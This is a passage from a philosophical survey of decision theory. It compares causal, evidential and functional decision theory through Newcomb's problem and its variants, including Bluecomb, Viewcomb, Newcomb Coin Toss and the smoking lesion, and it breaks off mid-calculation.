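Wells thinks that Newcomb's problem works the same way. Suppose the predictor relies on a brain scan and fills the opaque box if the scan shows a certain neural property E, which one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. Then the best explanation of one-boxers' wealth is that they tend to have E and that people with E usually get a full box, and this explanation doesn't depend on whether they choose well.

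This is a neat parallel, but it breaks down at a point which Wells relegates to a footnote. The agent in Bluecomb knows the colour of her own eyes, so her choice tells her nothing new about what the observer saw. Suppose that he judges eye colour correctly 99 percent of the time. Her expected payoffs, conditional on each choice, are then:

| | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with blue eyes | $990,000 | $991,000 |
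| Agent without blue eyes | $10,000 | $11,000 |

EDT therefore recommends two-boxing in Bluecomb, just as CDT does, so Wells has to invent a theory that gives the bad advice to one-box. Blue can also foresee that she would do better by taking both boxes, so Bluecomb is no counterexample to Ahmed and Price's version of the argument, which concerns options that foreseeably do worse. It does refute the cruder inference that a theory gives better advice if its followers are richer.

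One could repair the parallel by supposing that the agent doesn't know her own eye colour, having never seen a mirror, but knows that one-boxers usually have blue eyes. EDT may then recommend that she give up $1,000 for good news about her eyes. That looks foolish in the same way as choosing baseball to avoid a gene, and the repaired case is essentially Nozick's story. A one-boxer who already treats genes differently from predictors, as Yudkowsky does, will also treat eye colour differently from predictors.

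An obvious reason to treat the predicted choice differently from eye colour is that it varies with what an agent decides, at least in the sense that people who decide differently usually turn out to have had different predictions made about them. An agent's eye colour, if she knows it, doesn't vary with her decision. If the scanner detects the inclination that is about to become her decision, E looks more like an early stage of choosing than a trait like eye colour.

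This doesn't answer the causalist, who never denied that E goes along with the choice. She accepted a reliable predictor when she accepted the problem, and such a predictor needs a feature like E. Her point is that the scan is over, and an agent without E can't acquire it by deciding to take one box, any more than Green can acquire blue eyes. To make the difference between the two cases matter, a one-boxer must also assume that an agent deserves credit for a benefit when her choice is a reliable sign of it, even though the choice did nothing to produce it, which defenders of CDT deny.

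Wells's argument has a similar gap. He holds that we shouldn't praise or blame people for circumstances outside their control, and he counts the contents of the box as outside the agent's control because she can't causally affect them. Someone who thinks she controls the prediction in the relevant sense, because she is the person whose choice the predictor foresees, has no reason to accept that the contents are outside her control. Bluecomb is a good explanation of what the opportunity defence means, but it won't persuade anyone who didn't already think about control as Wells does.

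### Ahmed's voting machine

Ahmed attacks the defence with an idea from the philosophy of free will. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt described a man, Jones, who does something of his own accord while another man, Black, stands ready to make him do it if necessary. Black never has to step in. Frankfurt argued that Jones is responsible for what he did even though he couldn't have done anything else. Ahmed's argument needs only the claim that Black deprives Jones of the opportunity to do otherwise. He gets from there to a Newcomb problem by altering the story a little at a time:

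- Black wants Jones to vote for Obama rather than McCain, and has secretly put a chip in his brain. The chip watches for a pattern of activity that always precedes a decision to press the McCain button, though such a decision doesn't always follow it. If the pattern appears, Black makes Jones choose Obama. It never appears, and Jones votes for Obama unprompted. By the usual verdict on Frankfurt's cases, he had no opportunity to vote for McCain.
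- The chip watches, but Black can't interfere. Jones now has an opportunity to vote for McCain.
- Black can interfere with the voting machine but not with Jones. If the pattern appears, Black makes both buttons record a vote for Obama. Jones has an opportunity to press the McCain button, since nobody would stop him, but he has no opportunity to record a vote for McCain.
- The machine pays money instead of recording votes. Button O pays $1,000 and button M pays nothing. But if the pattern that precedes a choice of M appears, Black adds $1,000,000 whichever button Jones then presses. Jones knows all this. The pattern doesn't appear, and he presses O and gets $1,000.

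The payment machine is a Newcomb problem in which M corresponds to one-boxing and O to two-boxing. Jones gets an extra $1,000 by pressing O whether or not the chip has detected the pattern, so CDT recommends O. EDT recommends M as long as Jones thinks the chip detects the pattern for fewer than 99.9 percent of the people who press O.

Black has set things up so that nobody presses M without getting $1,000,000, just as he earlier set things up so that Jones couldn't vote for McCain. So Jones has an opportunity to press M, but no opportunity to press it without getting $1,000,000. It follows that he has an opportunity to get $1,000,000. Similarly, someone who can leave a building, but can't leave it without passing the guard, can pass the guard. If that is right, Jones can't blame a lack of opportunity for his getting only $1,000.

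Ahmed thinks the argument holds even if the chip occasionally misses. He compares two locked rooms, one with a padlock that Jones has no key to, and one with a combination lock with 100 million settings. Jones might open the combination lock by luck, but nobody would seriously say that he therefore has an opportunity to leave. Similarly, a tiny chance of pressing M and getting nothing isn't a real opportunity to do so.

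The best reply is to define opportunity more precisely. Suppose that Jones has an opportunity to get something only if, with the past held fixed, one of his options would have got it for him. The pattern didn't appear, so if Jones had pressed M he would have got nothing. On this definition he had an opportunity to press M without getting the million but no opportunity to get the million, so the opportunity defence stands.

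Ahmed accepts this, but points out that the definition also changes the verdict on the first voting case. The pattern didn't appear there either, so Black wasn't interfering, and if Jones had voted for McCain his vote would have counted. A causalist who adopts the definition must therefore say that Jones had an opportunity to vote for McCain. Ahmed claims to have shown only that nobody can consistently hold both that Black deprives Jones of an opportunity in the first case and that Jones lacks an opportunity to get rich in the last one.

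This is a problem for a causalist if she relies on cases like the first one to show that people can be responsible without having alternatives. Otherwise the problem seems minor, because she already holds the past fixed when she evaluates counterfactuals to calculate U, and she can say that Black was prepared to take the opportunity away but never did.

Ahmed also asks whether lacking an opportunity, in the causalist's sense, is enough of an excuse. In Frankfurt's story, Black waits until Jones has decided, and would then force him to comply if necessary. Jones would have complied whatever he decided, yet he seems responsible if he complied wholeheartedly. Perhaps two-boxers are likewise responsible for their relative poverty. Ahmed offers this only as a sketch, and it conflates being responsible for a choice with having chosen badly. Jones can be fully responsible for complying even if he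 was right to comply, and a two-boxer can accept full responsibility for taking both boxes and still deny that it was a mistake.

Ahmed's other example, which he takes from the philosopher William MacAskill, replaces the million dollars with a wish that would save a million terminally ill children, and the $1,000 with a stick of gum. Ahmed thinks it reasonable to blame someone who takes both boxes for gambling with other people's lives. A causalist will answer that the wish is already either in the box or not, so taking the gum can't change whether the children are saved. The higher stakes make one-boxing feel more urgent, but they don't give her a new reason to think that she can affect what is in the box.

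### Which long run is the fair one?

A causalist who rejects the comparison between one-boxers and two-boxers should say what comparison she would accept. Gallow approaches this question in *Riches and Rationality* through a conversation between Erica, who took one box on a game show and won $1 million, and Chloe, who took both and won $1,000. The show's predictor was 90 percent reliable.

Erica judges choices by their long-run average. If each of them made her choice repeatedly, Erica would average $900,000 and Chloe $101,000. Chloe objects that Erica would have more money in front of her. She also reminds Erica of an earlier round with two transparent boxes, in which a contestant called Fred saw a million in one box, left the $1,000 in the other, and went home richer than Erica, who saw no million. Erica agrees that Fred chose badly, but says his case is different because he had different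 evidence. She holds that people make the same choice only if they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires.

Erica and Chloe may not meet this standard themselves. In reply to a related argument of Ahmed's, Weatherson points out that a follower of CDT in Newcomb's problem believes her opaque box is empty, while a follower of EDT believes hers is full. Erica could say that only conditional probabilities matter, and that she and Chloe agree about how likely the million is given each choice. But a causalist doesn't think those are the probabilities that matter.

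Chloe first suggests comparing the two choices within a single long run. In the long run she expects as a two-boxer, the million is there 10 percent of the time, so two-boxing averages $101,000 and one-boxing would average $100,000. Both choices get the same opportunities, and Chloe comes out ahead. Erica objects that if someone took one box every time in Chloe's long run, the predictor would be right about that person only 10 percent of the time. Holding the money fixed makes one of the two people unpredictable, and Erica doesn't see how that can be a fair test of how to behave in front of a good predictor.

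After trying several repairs, Chloe gives up on finding a single long run. Instead, she considers each person in her own long run and measures how much wealth that person's choices create there compared with the alternative. By this measure, two-boxing creates $1,000 a round and one-boxing destroys $1,000 a round. Erica is richer only in the way that an heir is richer than a good investor. Chloe concludes that rationality shows in the wealth a person creates, and that total wealth is irrelevant.

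This is a clear improvement, because it explains what causalists admire in two-boxing without assuming that the predictor is unreliable. But it has a drawback, which Erica shows with another game. Each contestant must choose one of two envelopes. Envelope Y always holds $20. Envelope X holds $100 if the predictor expected the contestant to take Y, and nothing if he expected the contestant to take X. He is again right 90 percent of the time.

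| | Average payoff | What the other envelope would have paid | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes X | $10 | $20 | $10 |
| Takes Y | $20 | $90 | $70 |

Chloe's rule is to minimise the loss, so she takes X, expecting to leave with $10 on average when she could have had $20 for certain. She defends this as she defended two-boxing, by saying that being rational can leave people poor. But the opportunity defence fails here. Lewis could say that there was no million to be had, whereas the $20 in envelope Y was there every time and Chloe turned it down. Two-boxers would do well not to follow her here. They can defend their choice in Newcomb's problem more simply, by saying that they took all the money available.

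Gallow's dialogue ends without agreement. Erica concedes that leaving the thousands behind didn't cause the predictor to give her the millions. She still wants credit for them because leaving the thousands is evidence that the millions are there, but Chloe can't understand why that evidence would be enough.

### A standoff

Some philosophers conclude that the argument from riches can only end in deadlock. To see why, suppose a machine pays black-haired people $1,000,000 for pressing a button marked "black", blonde people $100 for pressing one marked "blonde", and nothing to anyone who presses the wrong button. People who press "black" will be much richer on average, but a blonde person who presses "blonde" still does the right thing. The comparison is unfair because the two groups differ in hair colour, which pressing a button doesn't change.

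Both sides could accept that a comparison of people's winnings is evidence about their rationality only if their circumstances were the same, apart from their decisions and whatever their decisions made a difference to. Whether the comparison is fair in Newcomb's problem then depends on what "making a difference" means. It is unfair if the phrase means causing, because the agent's choice has no effect on what is in the opaque box, but fair if it means being evidence for, because her choice is evidence of what is there. The argument from one-boxers' wealth should therefore persuade only people who have already rejected the causal reading, and with it CDT. Horgan, who favoured one box, called the dispute a stalemate, much as Lewis had called it a standoff.

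Wolfgang Schwarz (2021), in a blog post on Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, reaches the same verdict by asking when two people face the same choice. Ahmed counts choices as the same when the agents have the same information, and by that standard one-boxers end up richer. Schwarz also requires their boxes to have the same contents, and by that standard two-boxers end up richer. Ahmed objects that nobody can justify grouping people by the contents of their boxes without begging the question. Schwarz agrees, but adds that Ahmed can't justify his own grouping either.

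In 2016, Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden tried to break the deadlock with a case in which the causalist's choice is harder to defend. Houdini, who always predicts correctly, fills three crates, A, B and C, according to which one he expects the agent to choose. People who choose A get $1,000,000 and people who choose C get nothing. But B pays more than A if Houdini predicted A, and the same otherwise, so a causalist rules out A. She can then be sure that he didn't predict A. Given that, C pays more than B if he predicted B, and the same otherwise, so she rules out B as well. She chooses C, and all three crates are empty.

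A two-boxer gets $1,000 more than she would have got by taking one box, whereas someone who chooses C does no better than she would have done with A. Hare and Hedden think that this difference removes the stalemate. It probably doesn't, because the opportunity defence requires only that nothing better was available. All three crates were empty, so the person who chose C meets that requirement. Criticising her for getting nothing again requires comparing her with people whose crates were full.

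This deadlock slightly favours CDT. One-boxers use the argument from wealth to show that CDT gives bad advice, and it fails to show this if it persuades only people who already think so. Causalists need the opportunity defence only to explain why they are poor. It can't show that two-boxing is right, but they have other arguments for that. Weatherson doubts that supporters of EDT should want to use the argument from wealth at all. He thinks that for almost any two theories of rational choice, someone can design a case in which followers of one do better on average than followers of the other, including cases in which followers of EDT do worse.

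## Can a predictor also make evidential decision theory lose?

Weatherson's claim that followers of EDT sometimes do worse bears on a question Lewis raised in 1981. Gibbard and Harper's moral was that a good enough predictor can make irrational people rich and leave rational people poor. Lewis asked whether everyone could accept this, whatever rationality turns out to be. If so, one-boxers would have to stop treating their winnings as support for one-boxing. Lewis concluded, with regret, that one-boxers can consistently reject the moral, and he gave a short proof.

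### The predictor changes sides

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor leaves a million for people he expects to make the choice with the lower U. Lewis imagines the predictor announcing that he will now leave the million for people he expects to make the choice with the lower V, and will leave nothing if the two choices have equal V. The predictor is as accurate as before, and the agent believes him.

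To find out whether this story is possible, one has to ask which choice has the lower V. Write P(M | one) for the agent's probability that the million is there given that she takes one box, and P(M | both) for her probability that it is there given that she takes both. The V of one-boxing is P(M | one) × $1,000,000. The V of two-boxing is P(M | both) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Dividing both by a million leaves P(M | one) to be compared with P(M | both) + 0.001, and there are three cases:

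- P(M | one) is less than P(M | both) + 0.001. One-boxing is then irrational by EDT's standard, so the predictor leaves the million for people he expects to one-box. That makes P(M | one) close to 1 and P(M | both) close to 0. But 1 is not less than 0.001.
- The two are equal. Neither choice is irrational, so the predictor never leaves a million, and both probabilities are 0. But 0 does not equal 0.001.
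- P(M | one) is greater than P(M | both) + 0.001. Two-boxing is then irrational, so the predictor leaves the million for people he expects to two-box. That makes P(M | one) close to 0 and P(M | both) close to 1. But 0 is not greater than 1.001.

Every case ends in contradiction, so the story is impossible. By announcing that he will pay for a choice, the predictor makes that choice good news, and EDT then recommends it. The proof works for any predictor accurate enough to make EDT recommend one box in the original problem, even if he is far from infallible. If his reliability is R, the first case is consistent only when R < 1 − R + 0.001, or R < 0.5005, and the third only when R < 0.4995.

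CDT has no such protection, because two-boxing keeps the higher U whatever the predictor announces.

This is why Lewis calls the dispute a standoff. By the one-boxers' standard, irrationality "cannot be richly pre-rewarded, unless by surprise", and two-boxers never claimed to be surprised. The proof shows only that the one-boxers don't contradict themselves, not that they are right.

Lewis also answers an objection raised in discussion. Suppose the agent is certain she will do whatever EDT recommends. She reasons that the predictor won't have left her a million, since he pays only for irrational choices, so she should take both boxes for the $1,000. On this view the first case is the true one. Her probability of one-boxing is 0, so P(M | one) is undefined rather than close to 1, and the contradiction disappears. Lewis replies that someone who is certain what she will do is no longer deliberating,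 and that EDT can't then compare her options. If she is still deliberating, she must be unsure of something about herself, most plausibly which standard of rationality she will follow. This seems right, since even a 1 percent chance of one-boxing would define P(M | one) and bring the contradiction back.

### When both boxes are transparent

The proof also depends on the agent not knowing what is in the box. Suppose that both boxes are transparent and that the predictor puts in the million if he expects her to leave the $1,000 behind. Whatever she sees, she knows that taking both boxes will get her $1,000 more. As *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) observes, she learns nothing new about the contents from her decision, because she already knows them. EDT therefore recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does, and a good predictor foresees this. Followers of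 either theory usually find an empty box and leave with $1,000, while people who would leave the $1,000 behind, as FDT advises, usually find the million.

An evidentialist (a follower of EDT) can foresee all this the day before, including that the predictor richly rewards a choice she considers irrational. This looks like the kind of case Lewis had ruled out.

This case doesn't refute Lewis's proof, however, which assumes that when the agent chooses, she thinks the prediction is probably correct whichever act she performs. Someone looking at an empty box can't think that, since if she takes only the empty box, the predictor was wrong about her. P(M | one) is then 0, so the first case is no longer contradictory. Lewis's more careful conclusion was that an evidentialist can't be sure, when she chooses, that the irrational choice will be richly pre-rewarded and the rational one won't be. That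 also still holds, because she is sure that neither choice will bring her a million when she sees an empty box, and that both will when she sees a full one.

So the transparent boxes only limit Lewis's result to cases where the contents are hidden when the agent chooses. But this limit matters, because it gives two-boxers much of the common ground Lewis thought they couldn't have. Evidentialists must now admit that a predictor can make people who choose rationally by evidentialist standards foreseeably poorer than people who don't. To explain why they left with $1,000, evidentialists will probably use the opportunity defence, that there was no million to take.

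Schwarz reports that Ahmed tries to avoid this by counting an outcome as foreseeable only if the agent can foresee it from her evidence when she chooses. Someone who sees an empty box can't foresee getting a million from either choice, so two-boxing isn't foreseeably worse. Schwarz accepts that the cases differ in this technical sense but asks why this sense is the right one for judging a decision rule. Judging acts by what is foreseeable in Ahmed's sense means judging them by V, so the argument from riches again presupposes EDT.

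Schwarz illustrates why the contents matter to the comparison with a dinner where the host offers a five-star menu to anyone with a record of endorsing CDT, and rotten rat meat or stale bread to anyone with a record of endorsing EDT. The causalists eat better, but nobody would take that as evidence for CDT. An evidentialist can say the same about transparent boxes, but she then has to explain why hiding the contents makes the comparison fair again. Her only explanation is that everyone now has the same information.

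### Paying not to look

If seeing the contents costs evidentialists a million, they have a reason not to look. Wells describes a variant of Newcomb's problem, called Viewcomb, in which the agent may look inside the opaque box for free before choosing but must pay a fee to choose without looking. The predictor has forecast only whether she will take one box or two.

Suppose the predictor is right 90 percent of the time. An evidentialist knows that if she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, so she expects $101,000 from looking. If she doesn't look, she will take one box and expects $900,000, so she will pay up to $799,000 to avoid looking. A causalist looks, since looking is free, and takes both boxes.

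This conflicts with I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that it is always rational to gather more evidence before deciding if the cost is negligible. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) gives a related reason to think EDT has gone wrong, which is that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decision. He makes this precise with a principle called Desire Reflection, which the blog post *Desire Reflection* states as D₁(A) = E₁(D₂(A)). Here D₁(A) is how desirable act A is to the agent now, and E₁(D₂(A)) is how desirable she now expects it to be later.

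Newcomb's problem shows how EDT breaks this principle. An evidentialist who doesn't know what is in the opaque box values one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000. But she knows that whatever she learns about the contents, she will then value two-boxing $1,000 more than one-boxing. Averaged over what she might find, her later values equal Gibbard and Harper's U. So if she expects to learn the contents, she expects to agree with the causalist, and she will pay to avoid learning them.

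In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) discuss a similar problem in which not looking costs $1. They reject EDT, but they don't find this payment especially foolish. The evidentialist would like to commit to one-boxing but can't, so she pays a little to stop her later self from doing what she now considers a mistake. People sometimes leave their credit cards at home for the same reason.

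Viewcomb doesn't make evidentialists poor, either. Even an evidentialist who pays $100,000 averages $800,000, while a causalist averages $101,000. Someone who looked and then took one box regardless would average $900,000, but Wells attributes this to the predictor filling her box, not to good choices. An argument that EDT is wrong because its followers end up poorer needs a problem in which everyone's box is equally likely to hold the money.

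### A bet on the Yankees

Arntzenius had already proposed a problem of this kind, about baseball. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90 percent of their games. Before each game, the agent must either risk $2 to win $1 on the Yankees or risk $1 to win $2 on the Red Sox. Before she bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win her bet, but not which team will win.

| | Told that she will win | Told that she will lose | Average if she always makes this bet |
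|---|---|---|---|
| Bets on the Yankees | gains $1 | loses $2 | gains $0.70 |
| Bets on the Red Sox | gains $2 | loses $1 | loses $0.70 |

An evidentialist bets on the Red Sox whatever the predictor says, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. She loses an average of 70 cents a game. Arntzenius says that a causalist bets on the Yankees. The predictor's message on its own gives her no evidence about which team will win, so she still expects the Yankees to win nine games in ten, and she gains an average of 70 cents a game.

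Ahmed and Price answer that this combines two points of view. Before the agent hears the prediction, she expects to do better by betting on the Yankees, and EDT recommends that bet. After she hears it, she expects to do better by betting on the Red Sox, and EDT recommends that instead. Those who bet on the Red Sox win more among people told that they will win, and lose less among people told that they will lose. So EDT never recommends a bet that the agent expects, when she makes it, to do worse than the alternative. Schwarz is not persuaded, because anyone watching a long series of games would see the evidentialists losing money. Ahmed calls the winnings of one-boxers "overwhelming empirical evidence", and Schwarz thinks the same could be said of the baseball winnings.

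Wells raises a different objection to Arntzenius's case, that causalists don't reliably win it. Suppose a causalist hears that she will lose. Betting on the Yankees has the higher U only if she gives them more than a 2/3 chance of winning. But if she expects to bet on them and knows she will lose, she must expect them to lose. Betting on the Red Sox then looks better, but once she expects to do that, betting on the Yankees looks better again. Death in Damascus has the same instability. A causalist who foresees it would pay a small fee to silence the predictor, as an evidentialist would, so paying to avoid information isn't peculiar to EDT.

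### Newcomb Coin Toss

Wells wanted a case without this instability, in which the predictor doesn't influence the prize. In Newcomb Coin Toss, a distributor tosses a fair coin and puts either a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill in a box. The agent must take the box, but she can pay $3,000 for it or take it for free. Paying is absurd, since it leaves her $3,000 worse off whichever the box contains.

A predictor then forecasts whether she will pay for the box, and he sets a light according to his forecast and the contents:

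- If the box holds the cheque and he expects her to take it for free, he turns the light on.
- If it holds the bill and he expects her to pay, he turns the light off.
- In the other two situations he tosses another coin to decide.

The agent can see the light for free before she decides about the box, or pay $2,000 not to see it.

Suppose for simplicity that the predictor is never wrong. If the light is on, paying for the box is evidence that he expected her to pay. The box must then hold the cheque, because he would have turned the light off if it held the bill. So if she pays, she is certain to gain $3,000. If she takes the box for free, there is a 2/3 chance of the cheque and a 1/3 chance of the bill, for an expected gain of about $2,667. EDT therefore tells her to pay. If the light is off and she takes the box for free, it certainly holds the bill and she loses $4,000. If she pays, there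 is a 1/3 chance of the cheque, and her expected loss is about $3,667. EDT again tells her to pay.

| | Light on | Light off | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays $3,000 for the box | +$3,000 (a quarter of the time) | −$3,667 (three quarters of the time) | −$2,000 |
| Takes it for free | +$2,667 (three quarters of the time) | −$4,000 (a quarter of the time) | +$1,000 |

People who pay do better both among those who see the light on and among those who see it off, but they do worse overall. Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox. It arises here because people who take the box for free see the light on, which is good news, three times as often as people who pay. Both groups get equally good boxes, since the coin gives everyone the cheque half the time.

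An evidentialist who thinks ahead knows that if she sees the light, she will pay for the box and lose $2,000 on average. She therefore pays the $2,000 fee not to see it and takes the box for free. Including the fee, she gains $4,000 half the time and loses $6,000 the other half, for an average loss of $1,000 a round. A causalist looks at the light, takes the box for free whatever it shows, and gains $1,000 a round on average.

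Wells's appendix gives the calculation for a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time. With the light on, paying for the box is worth about $2,900 and taking it for free about $2,700. With the light off, the figures are about −$3,700 and −$3,900. At a price of $3,000, the result holds only if the predictor is right more than about 97 percent of the time. At 95 percent, an evidentialist would take the box for free when the light is on, and the example would no longer count against her. A lower price for the box would reduce the threshold.

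Wells doesn't claim to have found the case that Lewis thought impossible, because the predictor in Newcomb Coin Toss doesn't richly reward either choice in advance. He concludes that evidentialists are rich only when the game favours them, and that they are poorer when everyone has an equal chance of the cheque because they make worse decisions.

One reply is that evidentialists lose only because they can't commit in advance. If they could commit to seeing the light and taking the box for free, EDT would recommend doing so, and they would do as well as causalists. Some philosophers hold that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if it affects only agents who can't commit in advance. Wells answers that the causalists in his story can't do so either, and a weakness that both groups share can't explain why one of them does worse. This is convincing, but it also removes an excuse that a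 causalist might want in Newcomb's problem. She might say that she would have committed to one-boxing before the prediction if she could, but the evidentialists who leave with a million couldn't commit in advance either.

### Do the two players face the same problem?

In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed (2020) denies that Wells has described a single decision problem in which evidentialists do worse than causalists with the same opportunities. He derives four possible problems from Wells's example and argues that evidentialists do at least as well as causalists in each. He also claims that in another case causalists do worse than evidentialists with the same opportunities.

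His main complaint, as Weatherson explains it, is about the first stage, where the agent decides whether to see the light. The evidentialist knows that she will follow EDT at the second stage, and the causalist knows that she will follow CDT. They therefore have different evidence about what will happen if they look, so their winnings aren't directly comparable. Isaacs and Levinstein agree that the two agents don't face the same decision problem.

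Weatherson replies that one-boxers and two-boxers have different beliefs too. Wells's agents differ more deeply, since they expect different results even from the same act, looking at the light. But Wells's evidentialist expects to do badly after looking only because she expects to follow EDT, so it is odd to defend EDT by citing this difference.

Ahmed has a stronger case if he defends the two stages separately. Paying the fee makes sense for anyone who expects to follow EDT at the second stage, and Weatherson notes that a causalist who expected to become an evidentialist would pay it too. So any mistake must be in the plan to pay for the box after seeing the light. An evidentialist can defend that plan the way Ahmed and Price defended the bet on the Red Sox, by pointing out that people who pay do better than others who see the same light. But this will satisfy only someone who already accepts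 grouping people by the light they see.

### Paying for bad news

Isaacs and Levinstein think that EDT has a more embarrassing problem, one that needs no outside predictor. Kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. First, they put him through two rounds with a light that is either red or green. It is red with 90 percent probability if the coin landed tails and 10 percent probability if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that the light is red in any later round. The kidnappers then erase his memory of the round. John knows that he makes the same decision every time he sees red, and he is now looking at a red light.

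If John doesn't pay, his probability of torture is 0.9. If he does pay, this may be the second round, and the light may be red only because he paid in the first. That makes red a weaker sign of tails. His probability of torture if he pays is about 0.867 in a version of the case that avoids a dispute about how to reason after memory loss. Under EDT, he should therefore pay, as long as he cares enough about avoiding torture relative to keeping a dollar.

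Paying the dollar does nothing to prevent John's torture. Suppose 1,000 people face this choice and none of them pay. The coin toss results in torture for 500 of them, and the group sees 1,000 red lights, 900 of which are seen by people who will be tortured. If everyone pays, 500 people are still tortured, but the group sees 1,090 red lights, 945 of them seen by people who will be tortured. That share falls from 90% to about 87% only because there are more red lights. Under both CDT and FDT, John should keep his money.

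This is a stronger objection to EDT than Viewcomb. In Viewcomb, the evidentialist's payment changes what she will do later, which she cares about. John's only later decision is whether to pay another dollar. An evidentialist can still insist on counting red lights rather than people, but the same number of people are tortured either way.

### Weatherson's coin and demon

Weatherson's own example avoids Ahmed's complaint about different evidence. A chooser sees how a fair coin has landed, and a demon does not. The chooser then announces "Up" or "Down", and the demon guesses how the coin landed. The demon wants to guess correctly, and he has already predicted, almost infallibly, what the chooser would announce for each result. If the announcement tells him nothing or surprises him, he guesses at random. The chooser's payoffs are:

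| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

Every theory recommends Up after heads. After tails, the better choice depends on what the demon predicted. If he expected Up after tails, he guesses at random, so Up is worth 34 on average and Down is worth 22. If he expected Down, he takes Up as a sign of heads and Down as a sign of tails, so Up is worth 40 and Down is worth 44.

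An evidentialist assumes that the demon has predicted correctly, so she compares 34 for Up with 44 for Down and chooses Down. But her announcement then always reveals to the demon how the coin landed. She gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, for an average of 42. A follower of Gallow's version of CDT instead adds up each act's payoffs under the two predictions. The totals are 74 for Up and 66 for Down, so she always says Up. The demon learns nothing from her announcement and guesses at random, and she averages 127.

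Everyone would have said Up after heads, and everyone knows this, so the two choosers have the same beliefs when they see tails. But the example doesn't show that CDT generally beats EDT. Causal theorists disagree about cases like this, where neither act is better under both predictions. Some agree with EDT, some permit either act, and James Joyce thinks the answer depends on how likely the chooser initially thinks each act is.

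Gallow's theory doesn't deserve much credit for winning, either. Its followers say Up after tails because 74 is more than 66, not because doing so hides the coin from the demon after heads. Weatherson shows this by changing the 400 prize. If it were anything between 0 and 60, neither theory's advice would change, but evidentialists would end up richer. The size of this prize decides which theory wins, but the chooser can no longer get it by the time the theories disagree.

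Weatherson concludes that an argument from riches measures which theory it would have been best to adopt from the start, whereas EDT and CDT both judge an act by what can follow from it now. Defenders of either theory therefore can't consistently treat the other side's losses as a refutation, whether those are the evidentialists' losses in Newcomb Coin Toss or the causalists' losses in Newcomb's problem. The remaining objections to EDT, such as John's wasted dollar, don't depend on who ends up richest, because his payment looks foolish even if we don't compare him with anyone else.

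## Does it matter how the prediction is made?

So far, the predictor has been right with probability R, and his method has hardly mattered. He may have statistics on how people like the agent tend to choose, or he may know her well enough to work through her reasoning in his head. In the most extreme version, he runs a full simulation of her on a computer and watches which boxes it takes. Several writers think these differences change what she should do, and the case for FDT depends on at least one of them.

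### Calculators and lesions

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and her predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other shows it too, though neither affects the other. The displays match because both machines compute the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two physical systems *subjunctively depend* on a function when both compute it. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case, since a scribe who copies down a calculator's display also depends on the sum. A coincidental match is not subjunctive dependence. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

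On this view, a decision is the output of a function that takes beliefs and goals and returns an act. A predictor with a good model of the agent, whether in his head, on paper or in a computer, computes something close to the same function. His errors weaken the dependence between the prediction and the decision, as a faulty circuit in one of two calculators would weaken the dependence between their answers, but some dependence remains.

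The contrasting example is the smoking lesion problem, which goes back to the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In it, smoking and lung cancer are correlated only because an arterial lesion causes both. The lesion makes people love smoking, and 99 percent of the people who have it develop a fatal cancer, compared with 1 percent of those who don't. An agent who can't tell whether she has the lesion must decide whether to smoke. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000.

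If everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, the numbers are the same as in Newcomb's problem with R at 0.99. Refraining has a V of $990,000 and smoking has a V of $11,000, so EDT, applied without refinements, recommends refraining. CDT recommends smoking for the same reason that it recommends taking both boxes, and almost everyone agrees with CDT here.

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Gibbard and Harper thought that a rational agent, to be consistent, must either take both boxes and smoke or take one box and refrain from smoking. FDT recommends taking one box and smoking, because the prediction depends on what the agent's decision function returns and the cancer doesn't. Even a causalist treats the two cases differently. She would gladly bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor examined her but would see no point in binding herself not to smoke.

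### Where each theory intervenes

A causal graph makes the disagreement exact. It is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, and for Newcomb's problem it has two branches:

- predisposition → act → payoff
- predisposition → prediction → contents of the opaque box → payoff

The graph has the same shape if the lesion replaces the predisposition, smoking replaces the act and cancer replaces the prediction. All three theories evaluate an act by supposing that the agent performs it and working out what else would be different, but they differ over where to make the change.

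A follower of EDT intervenes on nothing. She conditions on the act as she would on any other piece of news, so she revises her beliefs about everything that goes with it, including her predisposition and therefore the prediction. A follower of CDT uses an operation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls "do". She sets the act by hand, cuts the arrow leading into it, and recalculates only what lies downstream. A follower of FDT replaces the predisposition with a variable for the output of her decision function. It has arrows to both the act and the prediction, and she applies "do" to that variable. Write E(V | …) for the expected payoff on a supposition, P for her beliefs, G for her graph and x for what she has observed. Each theory then picks the act *a* that makes one of these quantities largest:

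- EDT: E(V | act = *a*, x)
- CDT: E(V | do(act = *a*), x)
- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = *a*))

In Newcomb's problem, a follower of FDT first supposes that her function returns "one box". She then takes one box, and because the prediction changes with the function's output, the opaque box is full with probability 0.99 and she expects $990,000. Next she supposes that the function returns "two boxes". The opaque box is now full with probability 0.01, and she expects $11,000. The first amount is larger, so her function returns "one box".

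The lesion problem takes more work, because the lesion acts by changing what people like. There are really two decision functions, one for people who enjoy smoking and one for people who slightly dislike it, and the agent can't tell which of them is hers. Suppose it is the first. Write p for her probability that she has the lesion, and q for her probability that the other function would return "smoke". The expected payoffs are:

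smoke: p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

refrain: p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

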